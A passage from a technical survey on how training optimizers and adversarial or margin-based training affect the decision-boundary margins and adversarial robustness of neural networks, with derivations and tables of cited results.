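Their formula for the distribution of this constant puts its median at about 0.38. At that value, reducing the gap to 0.05 takes about 10,000 steps, but reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 10¹⁷. So in this problem, gradient descent gets close to the best input margin fairly easily and is slow only in the last few percent. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be at least as slow, because they can contain a small network like this one, but they do not prove it.

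### Directions that training does not change

The boundary in the two-neuron network stays off-centre because gradient descent never changes w₁ − b₁ or w₂ + b₂. With high-dimensional inputs, training can leave far more of the initial weights unchanged. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, the training inputs lie in a subspace, so the weight components perpendicular to it receive no gradient.

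Longer training helps against attacks in these directions only by increasing the output that an attacker has to overcome. Suppose that ℓ of the d input directions are unused, and that k of the m neurons are active at x and oppose its predicted class. With high probability, the universal perturbation described earlier then has length at most

8√2 × |f(x)| × (m/k) × √(d/ℓ)

The output grows only like ln t, so doubling it means squaring the number of steps. In practice, training effectively stops early. Melamed and colleagues point out that once the smallest output margin reaches about (log d)², where d is the input dimension, the examples at that margin contribute a gradient smaller than any fixed power of 1/d. An input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has length √d, which is far larger than (log d)² when d is very large.

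The theorem's constants matter at ordinary input sizes. If half the directions are unused and a quarter of the neurons are active and opposing, the bound is 64 times the output. An input with 784 coordinates of size 1 has a norm of only 28, so the theorem does not guarantee a short attack on images as small as MNIST's.

Starting from smaller weights moves the boundary away from the data more effectively than training longer. If the initial weights have standard deviation β, the part of the input gradient in the unused directions very likely has length at most β√(2ℓ), even when every neuron is active. The standard choice is β = 1/√d. Reducing it to 1/(√2·d) limits this part of the gradient to 1/√d, so an output of about 1 corresponds to a distance of order √d from the boundary in these directions. For d = 784, the initial weights are then about 40 times smaller than the standard choice.

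Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has the same effect. With step size η and decay strength λ, it multiplies the untrained part of the weights by (1 − ηλ)^T over T steps. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking this part 40-fold takes about 74,000 steps.

Neither remedy protects against attacks within the data subspace. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto its 32 main directions, trained three-layer networks on the result and attacked 200 points. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks that stayed within it.

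### Long training on images

Most directions in real images have small but nonzero variance. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) argues that gradient descent learns these directions slowly. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, it shows that the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio between the large and small standard deviations, so a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation takes about 100 times as many steps. The delay matters if the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, because the best classifier then has to use the low-variance ones too.

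Their experiments seem to show very large gains in robustness from longer training. They trained convolutional networks on unperturbed images for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy kept rising long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. The MNIST network trained with KFAC, a method that adapts the steps to the curvature of the loss, reached about 80% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. The CIFAR-10 network, trained without KFAC, reached about 60% at 8/255, compared with the 47% they quote for an adversarially trained network.

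Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) call this late improvement "delayed robustness" in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched its ordinary accuracy after 200,000. Both groups found that the gains disappeared when they added batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations using batch averages.

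The size of these gains is doubtful because both groups measured robustness with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains, PGD can't find an adversarial example when that gradient is almost zero, even if the input is vulnerable. Very long training makes the gradient this small, and in 32-bit arithmetic it becomes exactly zero once the true class's score leads all the others by more than about 104. The Carlini–Wagner attack that Lyu and Li used avoids this problem because it uses the scores instead of the loss.

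Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide more reliable evidence in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They used AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one that needs no gradients, and still found that robustness rose late in training. The late gain is therefore probably real. But the perturbations were small, with a size of 0.03 on MNIST and 0.001 on the internal word representations of the language model Pythia 160M, so these tests do not confirm robustness at sizes close to 0.3.

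It is also unclear whether margin maximization causes the gain. Humayun and colleagues observed that the kinks of the network's neurons move away from the data late in training and gather near the decision boundary. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), this lowers the network's local sensitivity around the training data. Lower sensitivity should make the boundary recede faster than expected from the parameter margin, but in Lyu and Li's experiment it receded more slowly.

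Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the movement of the kinks to "massive activations", a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Setting the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing four random activations made almost no difference. Zeroing the largest ones also lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so the network was damaged in other ways too. Most of the networks in these studies are not homogeneous, and none of the studies compares robustness with the parameter margin.

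### Faster margin maximization

If the problem is only that gradient descent is slow, a faster optimizer might solve it. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (Wang, Min and Wu, 2023) compares four methods for linear classifiers. For these classifiers, the parameter margin is also the ℓ2 input margin, so the same rate applies to both.

| Method | Upper bound on the gap to the largest margin after t steps |
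|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Order 1/ln t |
| Normalized gradient descent | Order 1/t |
| Dual acceleration | About order 1/t² |
| Progressive rescaling | Exponentially small in t |

Normalized gradient descent divides each gradient by the loss, so the steps don't shrink as the loss falls. Lyu and Li's schedule is based on the same idea. With normalized gradient descent, w₁ − w₂ in the two-neuron example above would start at 3 and grow by exactly η at every step. Reaching a gap of 0.01 would take about 1,940 steps instead of 10⁴⁴.

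Each example's term in the gradient has a factor e^(−q). After rescaling, these factors approach the KKT coefficients λᵢ. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) speeds up this convergence with Nesterov acceleration, a standard momentum technique, and constructs the classifier from the resulting factors.

Wang and colleagues explain why normalized gradient descent is still fairly slow. The weight vector w keeps returning to a region at a roughly fixed distance from the line along the max-margin direction. The error in its direction is this distance divided by the length of w, which grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Their method periodically stretches w, which leaves the classifier unchanged but moves w to where the gradient pulls it more strongly towards the line. A few normalized steps then reduce the distance again. If the length grows exponentially from round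 to round, the error shrinks exponentially.

The proof requires linearly separable data, a start from zero weights, and margin examples that span the same space as the full training set. The zero start is important. In the two-neuron network, scaling up the parameters also scales up w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂, which gradient steps never reduce. If the parameters' lengths grew exponentially, the steps would soon be too small relative to them to correct the boundary, which would stall short of the midpoint. Normalized gradient descent without rescaling does not have this problem.

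Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that, for ReLU networks in general, large steps can overshoot or can permanently switch off neurons, and that faster methods may not be biased toward the same solutions as gradient descent. Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent allows the learning rate to grow roughly in proportion to 1/𝓛, but it does not cover ReLU networks.

Wang and colleagues also used progressive rescaling to train a homogeneous version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. It achieved higher test accuracy than gradient descent and normalized gradient descent, but they did not test the network's robustness. If every KKT point for a dataset is non-robust, converging to one faster would not make the network robust.

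## Do other optimizers or adversarial training bring the two margins together?

Changing the optimizer changes which norm of the weights appears in the parameter margin. This can align the two margins for a chosen type of attack in linear classifiers, but nobody has shown that it does so in nonlinear networks. Adversarial training builds an input distance ε into the constraints. If the network correctly classifies every perturbation of the training points up to size ε, the boundary is more than ε away from all of them, but which of the networks that achieve this training favors still depends on the weight norm.

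### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent belongs to a family of algorithms called steepest descent. Each algorithm measures the size of an update in its own norm and takes the update that lowers the loss fastest for its size. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change and gives sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount. The ℓ1 norm adds up all the changes and gives coordinate descent, which moves only the parameter with the largest gradient. If the gradient is (3, −1), gradient descent moves in the direction (−3, 1), sign descent in the direction (−1, 1) and coordinate descent in the direction (−1, 0).

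*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to the whole family of steepest descent algorithms. Once a homogeneous network's total exponential loss is below 1, the smoothed margin log(1/𝓛)/‖θ‖^L never decreases, where ‖θ‖ is the norm that defines the algorithm. Every limit point of the direction of θ is a KKT direction of the max-margin problem with the same norm. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and does not show that the direction converges.

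The proof that the margin rises is shorter than the one for gradient flow. Let s be the speed of θ in the algorithm's norm.

1. The loss falls at the rate s², because the dual norm of the gradient also equals s.
2. The length ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most s, so ‖θ‖^L grows at a relative rate of at most Ls/‖θ‖.
3. As in the proof for gradient flow, −θ·∇𝓛 is at least L𝓛 log(1/𝓛), and the definition of the dual norm makes it at most ‖θ‖s. Combining these with step 1, log(1/𝓛) grows at a relative rate of at least Ls/‖θ‖.

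The numerator therefore grows at least as fast as the denominator. Step 1 holds only in the norm that defines the algorithm, so the proof doesn't apply to a margin in any other norm.

On two MNIST digits, sign descent reached a larger margin relative to ‖θ‖∞, and gradient descent reached a larger one relative to ‖θ‖₂. (Tsilivis and colleagues name each margin after the dual norm, so what they call the ℓ1 margin is the margin relative to ‖θ‖∞.)

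A second experiment used labels generated by a small, sparse network. Coordinate descent generalized better than gradient descent, as expected from its preference for sparse weights. But when Tsilivis and colleagues started with gradient descent and switched to coordinate descent as soon as the network fitted the data, most of the benefit disappeared. The early phase of training, which the theorem doesn't cover, seems to have mattered more than the late growth of the margin.

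### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. When gradients change slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, sets all nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam converges to a KKT direction for the norm ‖θ‖∞, and Muon to one for the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The theorems assume that the direction of θ converges and that the output is a smooth function of the parameters, which allows squared ReLU but not ReLU. The learning rate must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−1/2) for a two-layer network. The analysis omits the small constant that keeps Adam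 from dividing by zero.

In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. Adam and a version of sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins. The same pattern appeared with ReLU.

For a bias-free fully connected network, the ℓ2 input margin is at least as large as the parameter margin in Muon's norm, which is the largest spectral norm of any layer. This is because the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant, and that product is at most the largest spectral norm raised to the power L. This argument avoids the loss from replacing spectral norms with Frobenius norms, but it still gives only a lower bound on the input margin.

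The condition on Adam's learning rate is essential. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) find that when the learning rate is proportional to t^α, the margin Adam maximizes depends on α.

| Schedule | Range of α for three layers | Norm in Adam's max-margin problem |
|---|---|---|
| α < 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | ℓ∞, for smooth networks |
| 1/L − 1 ≤ α ≤ 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞, if the gradient converges to a direction with no zero entries |
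| α > 1/L − ½ | Above −0.17 | A weighted ℓ2 norm that differs from run to run |

The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network of order above 2. With such a schedule, the gradients shrink slightly faster than Adam discounts old ones. The large early gradients therefore keep influencing the divisor, and the divisors of different parameters settle into fixed proportions. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a separate step size for each parameter. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no fixed norm describes Adam's limiting direction. In a network with one neuron per layer and two fixed training points, they can vary this direction continuously by changing only the starting weights.

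The loss also falls much faster than under gradient descent with a constant step size. In the long run, each step multiplies it by about √β₂, where β₂ is the decay factor in Adam's running average of squared gradients. At the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps. To leading order, this rate does not depend on the learning rate.

Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images. The learning-rate schedule with α = −0.7 gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, while constant and nearly constant rates gave small margins that decreased late in training. The constant in Adam's denominator also affects which margin Adam increases. With the default value, Tsilivis and colleagues saw Adam first increase the ℓ∞ margin, as sign descent does. It then shifted slowly towards the ℓ2 margin once the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, by which point a typical run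 would have stopped.

None of these experiments measured input margins, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon* lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

### Matching the optimizer to the attack

For a linear classifier without a bias, the optimizer's norm determines which attacks the classifier resists best. The earlier training set, with (2, 1) labelled +1 and (−2, −1) labelled −1, illustrates this. Each optimizer minimizes its own norm of w, and the distance to the boundary, measured in the attack's norm, is the output margin divided by the dual of that norm applied to w.

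| Optimizer | Limiting direction of w | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent gives the largest ℓ1 distance, gradient descent the largest ℓ2 distance, and coordinate descent the largest ℓ∞ distance. Coordinate descent is therefore the best choice of the three for resisting ℓ∞ attacks.

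This recipe depends on w being both the parameter vector and the input gradient. In a nonlinear network, the norm of θ combines the weights of all layers and is not the dual of any norm on the inputs. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* points out that the difficulty arises even in models that are linear in their weights but apply a nonlinear transformation to the input. Without further assumptions about the transformation, it is unclear how to compute the relevant margin.

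The earlier networks for 10,000 orthogonal training points show how badly the recipe can fail. Network A has one neuron per point with a negative bias, B has one neuron per point without a bias, and C has one neuron per class. Their ℓ∞ input margins are 50, 0.02 and 0.01. The next table gives their parameter margins in four norms, with each neuron rescaled to minimize the norm used. The last row leaves out the biases, which do not affect the Lipschitz constant.

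| Norm of θ | Optimizer | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00125 |
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| ℓ∞ | Sign descent | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest spectral norm | Muon | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A is by far the most robust network but has the smallest parameter margin in every row. The mismatch is larger in the ℓ1 norm than in the ℓ2 norm, even though ℓ1 is the right choice against ℓ∞ attacks on a linear classifier. C's parameter margin is about 500,000 times A's in ℓ1 and 7,000 times in ℓ2, because the ℓ1 norm penalizes A's 10,000 separate neurons more heavily. A larger parameter margin in any of these norms can therefore go with a much smaller input margin, though these three networks don't show where each optimizer would converge.

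### When only some parameters count

The norm changes even under plain gradient flow in quasi-homogeneous networks, where biases in later layers, residual connections or normalization layers make parameters scale at different rates. Kunin and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, gradient flow converges to a KKT point of a max-margin problem whose norm includes only the parameters with the highest rate. In ResNet-18, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. In an ordinary two-layer network with an output bias, only that bias has the highest rate. The proof assumes that the rescaled parameters converge and that the network can't fit the data without the highest-rate parameters.

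Kunin and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how this can harm robustness. The training data fill two balls of radius r in three dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, where μ = (0.87, 0.43, 0.25) has length 1. In the homogeneous version, each weight is a single parameter. The quasi-homogeneous version keeps this for the first weight but makes each of the others a product of several parameters. Both versions can represent every linear classifier, but only the first weight counts towards the norm in the quasi-homogeneous version.

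They derive a formula for the distance between each boundary and the balls. It gives these values:

| Radius of the balls | Input margin, homogeneous | Input margin, quasi-homogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.05 |

Smaller balls are easier to separate, and the homogeneous classifier's input margin grows as they shrink, but the quasi-homogeneous classifier's margin eventually collapses. The second and third coordinates of μ have a combined length of 0.5, so a classifier that ignores the first coordinate has its boundary at most 0.5 from each centre. When the radius is just above 0.5, this classifier almost separates the balls, and a small first weight is enough to separate them completely. Minimizing that weight leaves the boundary nearly touching the data.

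Below a radius of 0.5, the first weight is no longer necessary and the theorem doesn't apply. In simulations, the network stopped using this weight and its input margin recovered, but the margin collapsed again at a radius of 0.25, where the third coordinate alone is enough.

### The adversarial output margin

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause within a distance ε. The corresponding adversarial output margin is

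min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(θ; x + δ)

It is positive exactly when the example's input margin exceeds ε, so a network that fits the adversarial training set has an input margin above ε at every training point. Ordinary training does not guarantee input margins above a distance chosen in advance.

However, the adversarial output margin scales with the weights just as the ordinary one does, so training can still keep reducing the loss by lengthening θ. *The Price of Implicit Bias* restates a theorem by Lyu and Zhu about where this leads. If the loss tends to zero and the worst perturbation of each example does not change when θ is rescaled, gradient flow converges to a KKT direction of this problem:

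minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to every adversarial output margin being at least 1

Any network whose input margins all exceed ε can satisfy the constraints after rescaling. Among these networks, the problem favours the one with the smallest weight norm, which need not be the one with the largest input margin. The earlier Lipschitz argument, applied from the edge of the ε-ball, gives a slightly stronger guarantee for fully connected ReLU networks and ℓ2 attacks:

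input margin ≥ ε + L^(L/2) × adversarial output margin / ‖θ‖^L

The orthogonal data set shows how far this may be from the best possible. The next table compares networks that have one neuron per training point but differ in how far from the origin each neuron switches on. The last column gives the smallest adversarial output margin divided by ‖θ‖², for ℓ2 attacks with ε = 5.

| Position of the kink | ℓ2 input margin | Parameter margin | Adversarial parameter margin |
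|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Network B) | 1.41 | 0.0050 | Negative |
| 0.43 | 13.1 | 0.0046 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 0.0035 | 0.0032 |
| 25 | 70.7 | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |

Network B has the largest ordinary parameter margin, but adversarial training rules it out because an attacker can flip its predictions at a distance of 1.41, below the required 5. The network with its kinks at 0.43 has the largest adversarial parameter margin in this family. Its input margin of 13.1 is well above 5 but less than a fifth of the possible 70.7. Moving the kinks further out would increase the input margin, but the weight norm would grow enough to reduce the adversarial parameter margin. Networks that share neurons between points might have still larger adversarial parameter margins.

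### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the output margin by ε‖w‖₁. The adversarial output margin is therefore y w·x − ε‖w‖₁, and the logistic loss becomes

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖₁))

The ℓ1 norm in this loss comes from the attack, but gradient descent still maximizes the margin relative to the ℓ2 norm of w. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves that gradient descent converges in direction to the vector w with ‖w‖₂ = 1 that maximizes the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ over the training examples. The result holds for any constant step size, as long as some linear classifier correctly classifies every training example under all the allowed perturbations.

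On the two training points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the limiting direction is (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for ε up to 1, and (1, 0) for larger ε. If the second coordinate is repeated a hundred times, so that the positive example is a 2 followed by a hundred 1s, the first weight is again proportional to 2 − ε and the others to 1 − ε. The largest possible ℓ∞ input margin is 2 in both cases.

| Training radius ε | ℓ∞ input margin, one extra coordinate | ℓ∞ input margin, a hundred extra coordinates |
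|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | 2 | 2 |

In the larger problem, adversarial training at ε = 0.9 barely improves on ordinary training, because spreading the weight over a hundred coordinates keeps ‖w‖₂ small. The boundary moves much further from the data only when ε is close to the margin that ordinary training achieves.

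Earlier work had proved convergence to this direction only for step sizes exponentially small in the input dimension. Feng and Paudice also improve the known rate. They show that the distance between the direction of w and its limit is at most a constant times (ln ln t)/ln t, and they give a two-point data set on which it shrinks at exactly this rate. This expression is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion, so margin maximization is still slow under adversarial training.

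For any radius and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the adversarial loss is still above a positive constant after that many steps. On such data, the loss also increases infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually decreases at every step.

### The price of implicit bias

Since the optimizer's norm still matters during adversarial training, a poor choice may reduce robustness on new inputs. *The Price of Implicit Bias* studies this effect. For linear classifiers, it proves that steepest descent in any ℓr norm converges to the smallest adversarial output margin relative to ‖w‖_r that is as large as possible. An equivalent description is that training minimizes

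‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖*

while keeping the ordinary output margins at 1 or more. Here ‖w‖* is the dual of the attack's norm, and λ grows with ε. A larger training radius thus gives the attack's norm more influence. At the largest ε that any linear classifier can withstand, all the optimizers reach the same classifier.

The paper compared gradient descent and coordinate descent on synthetic data with 512 features, training against ℓ∞ attacks. When both the inputs and the true classifier had many nonzero entries, the two methods generalized about equally well without an attacker. Under adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which favours a small ℓ1 norm of w, also did better than gradient descent directly on w.

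Even for linear models, matching the norms is not always best for new inputs. When the true classifier used many features but each input had only a few nonzero entries, coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent in some runs with ε > 0. The paper's theoretical bounds also favour a small ℓ2 norm in this case. Coordinate descent on unperturbed data still finds the largest ℓ∞ input margin on the training points, but that margin does not determine accuracy on other inputs.

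In the neural-network experiments, sign descent gave better robustness to ℓ∞ attacks than gradient descent. This differs from the linear case, where sign descent is the wrong choice against ℓ∞ attacks because it minimizes ‖w‖∞ instead of ‖w‖₁. The paper trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases to distinguish 2s from 7s, using 250 MNIST images. Without perturbations, the two methods had nearly the same test accuracy. With ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.2, both fitted every perturbed training image, but sign descent had 4.11 percentage points higher robust test accuracy, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy also declined late in training with gradient descent, but not with sign descent.

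For convolutional networks with biases, gradient descent instead gave the more robust networks. The difference between the optimizers grew as the training radius increased and the number of examples fell. So the choice of optimizer affects robustness, but nobody can yet predict from the norms which optimizer will do better on a given network.

### Training on the input margin itself

A more direct approach is to include the distance to the decision boundary in the training objective. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) does this for every correctly classified example whose input margin is below a chosen maximum, and uses an ordinary classification loss for misclassified examples.

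The method needs the gradient of the input margin with respect to the weights. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If a change in the weights raises y f at the boundary point x + δ*, that point is now correctly classified and the boundary has moved outwards. For the ℓ2 norm and a smooth network with two classes, the gradient of the input margin is

∇_θ [y f(θ; x + δ*)] / ‖∇ₓ f(θ; x + δ*)‖₂

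Following the gradient of the input margin raises the output at the nearest boundary point, x + δ*, whereas ordinary training raises it at x. In a homogeneous network, θ·∇_θ f = L f at every input. Since f is zero at x + δ*, this gradient is perpendicular to θ. A small step along it changes the direction of θ but, to first order, not its length. Simply making the weights larger therefore does not improve the objective.

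Ding and colleagues also explain that adversarial training with a fixed ε increases a lower bound on an example's input margin if ε is smaller than the current margin, and an upper bound if ε is larger. MMA training instead uses each example's own estimated margin as its radius. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it matched the best adversarially trained networks without careful tuning of ε.

MMA training's weakness is that it only approximates δ*, which takes a lot of computation to find. It runs PGD to choose a direction, then searches along that direction for the boundary. If the boundary is closer in another direction, the method overestimates the margin and trains at the wrong point. Liu and Chan (2022) note in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* that MMA-trained networks do worse under the stronger AutoAttack than networks trained with standard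 PGD adversarial training or its variant TRADES.

Liu and Chan estimate the distance to the boundary without searching for it. They divide the gap between two classes' scores by the length of the gap's input gradient and call the result the effective margin. To enlarge it, they penalize the squared lengths of the scores' input gradients at the training points. Weight decay instead penalizes all the weights, whether or not they make the output sensitive to input changes near the data.

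The next table shows the percentage of test images that networks classified correctly under ℓ∞ PGD attacks. For each method, it gives the best result among the penalty strengths reported.

| Training method | MNIST, fully connected, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, convolutional, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with weight decay | 48.4 | 4.2 |
| Standard, with gradient penalty | 87.6 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial | 92.6 | 32.6 |
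| Adversarial, with gradient penalty | 92.8 | 33.4 |

Controlling local sensitivity helped far more than controlling the weights, even without adversarial examples in training. Adding the gradient penalty to adversarial training helped little in these small networks. In a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.3% to 52.2% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.4% to 85.7%. Liu and Chan did not report AutoAttack results for the gradient penalty without adversarial training, so the figures in the second row may be too high.

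*Does simple trump complex?* compared several losses based on the input margin, using the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The simplest loss, adapted from Elsayed and colleagues, uses the same linear estimate of distance and penalizes examples whose estimated margin is too small. The most elaborate method, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point and computes how the distance to it changes with the weights. The table shows the version of each method that was most robust to APGD-CE, a refined form of PGD and one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

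| Training loss | Unperturbed accuracy (%) | APGD-CE accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear estimate | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Linear estimate, after a period of standard training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| The same, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Boundary search in place of the linear estimate | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
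| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

AutoAttack removes almost all of the exponential penalty's robustness but almost none of DyART's, even though the penalty appears much better than DyART under APGD-CE alone. The version with a boundary search also failed, so a more accurate distance estimate did not help by itself. Brooks, Davel and Mouton, who ran the comparison, suspect that DyART succeeds because it computes the gradient of the margin more accurately.

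The way training uses the linear estimate supports this explanation. Computing the estimate's full gradient takes a lot of computation, so the method treats the denominator, which is the length of the input gradient, as a constant. Although the loss is written in terms of input distance, the weight updates then follow only the gradient of the numerator, the output margin. They push up the network's scores, and any reduction in its sensitivity to the input is incidental. Large scores can also make the gradients that APGD-CE follows vanish, which would explain why the networks looked robust under APGD-CE but not under AutoAttack.
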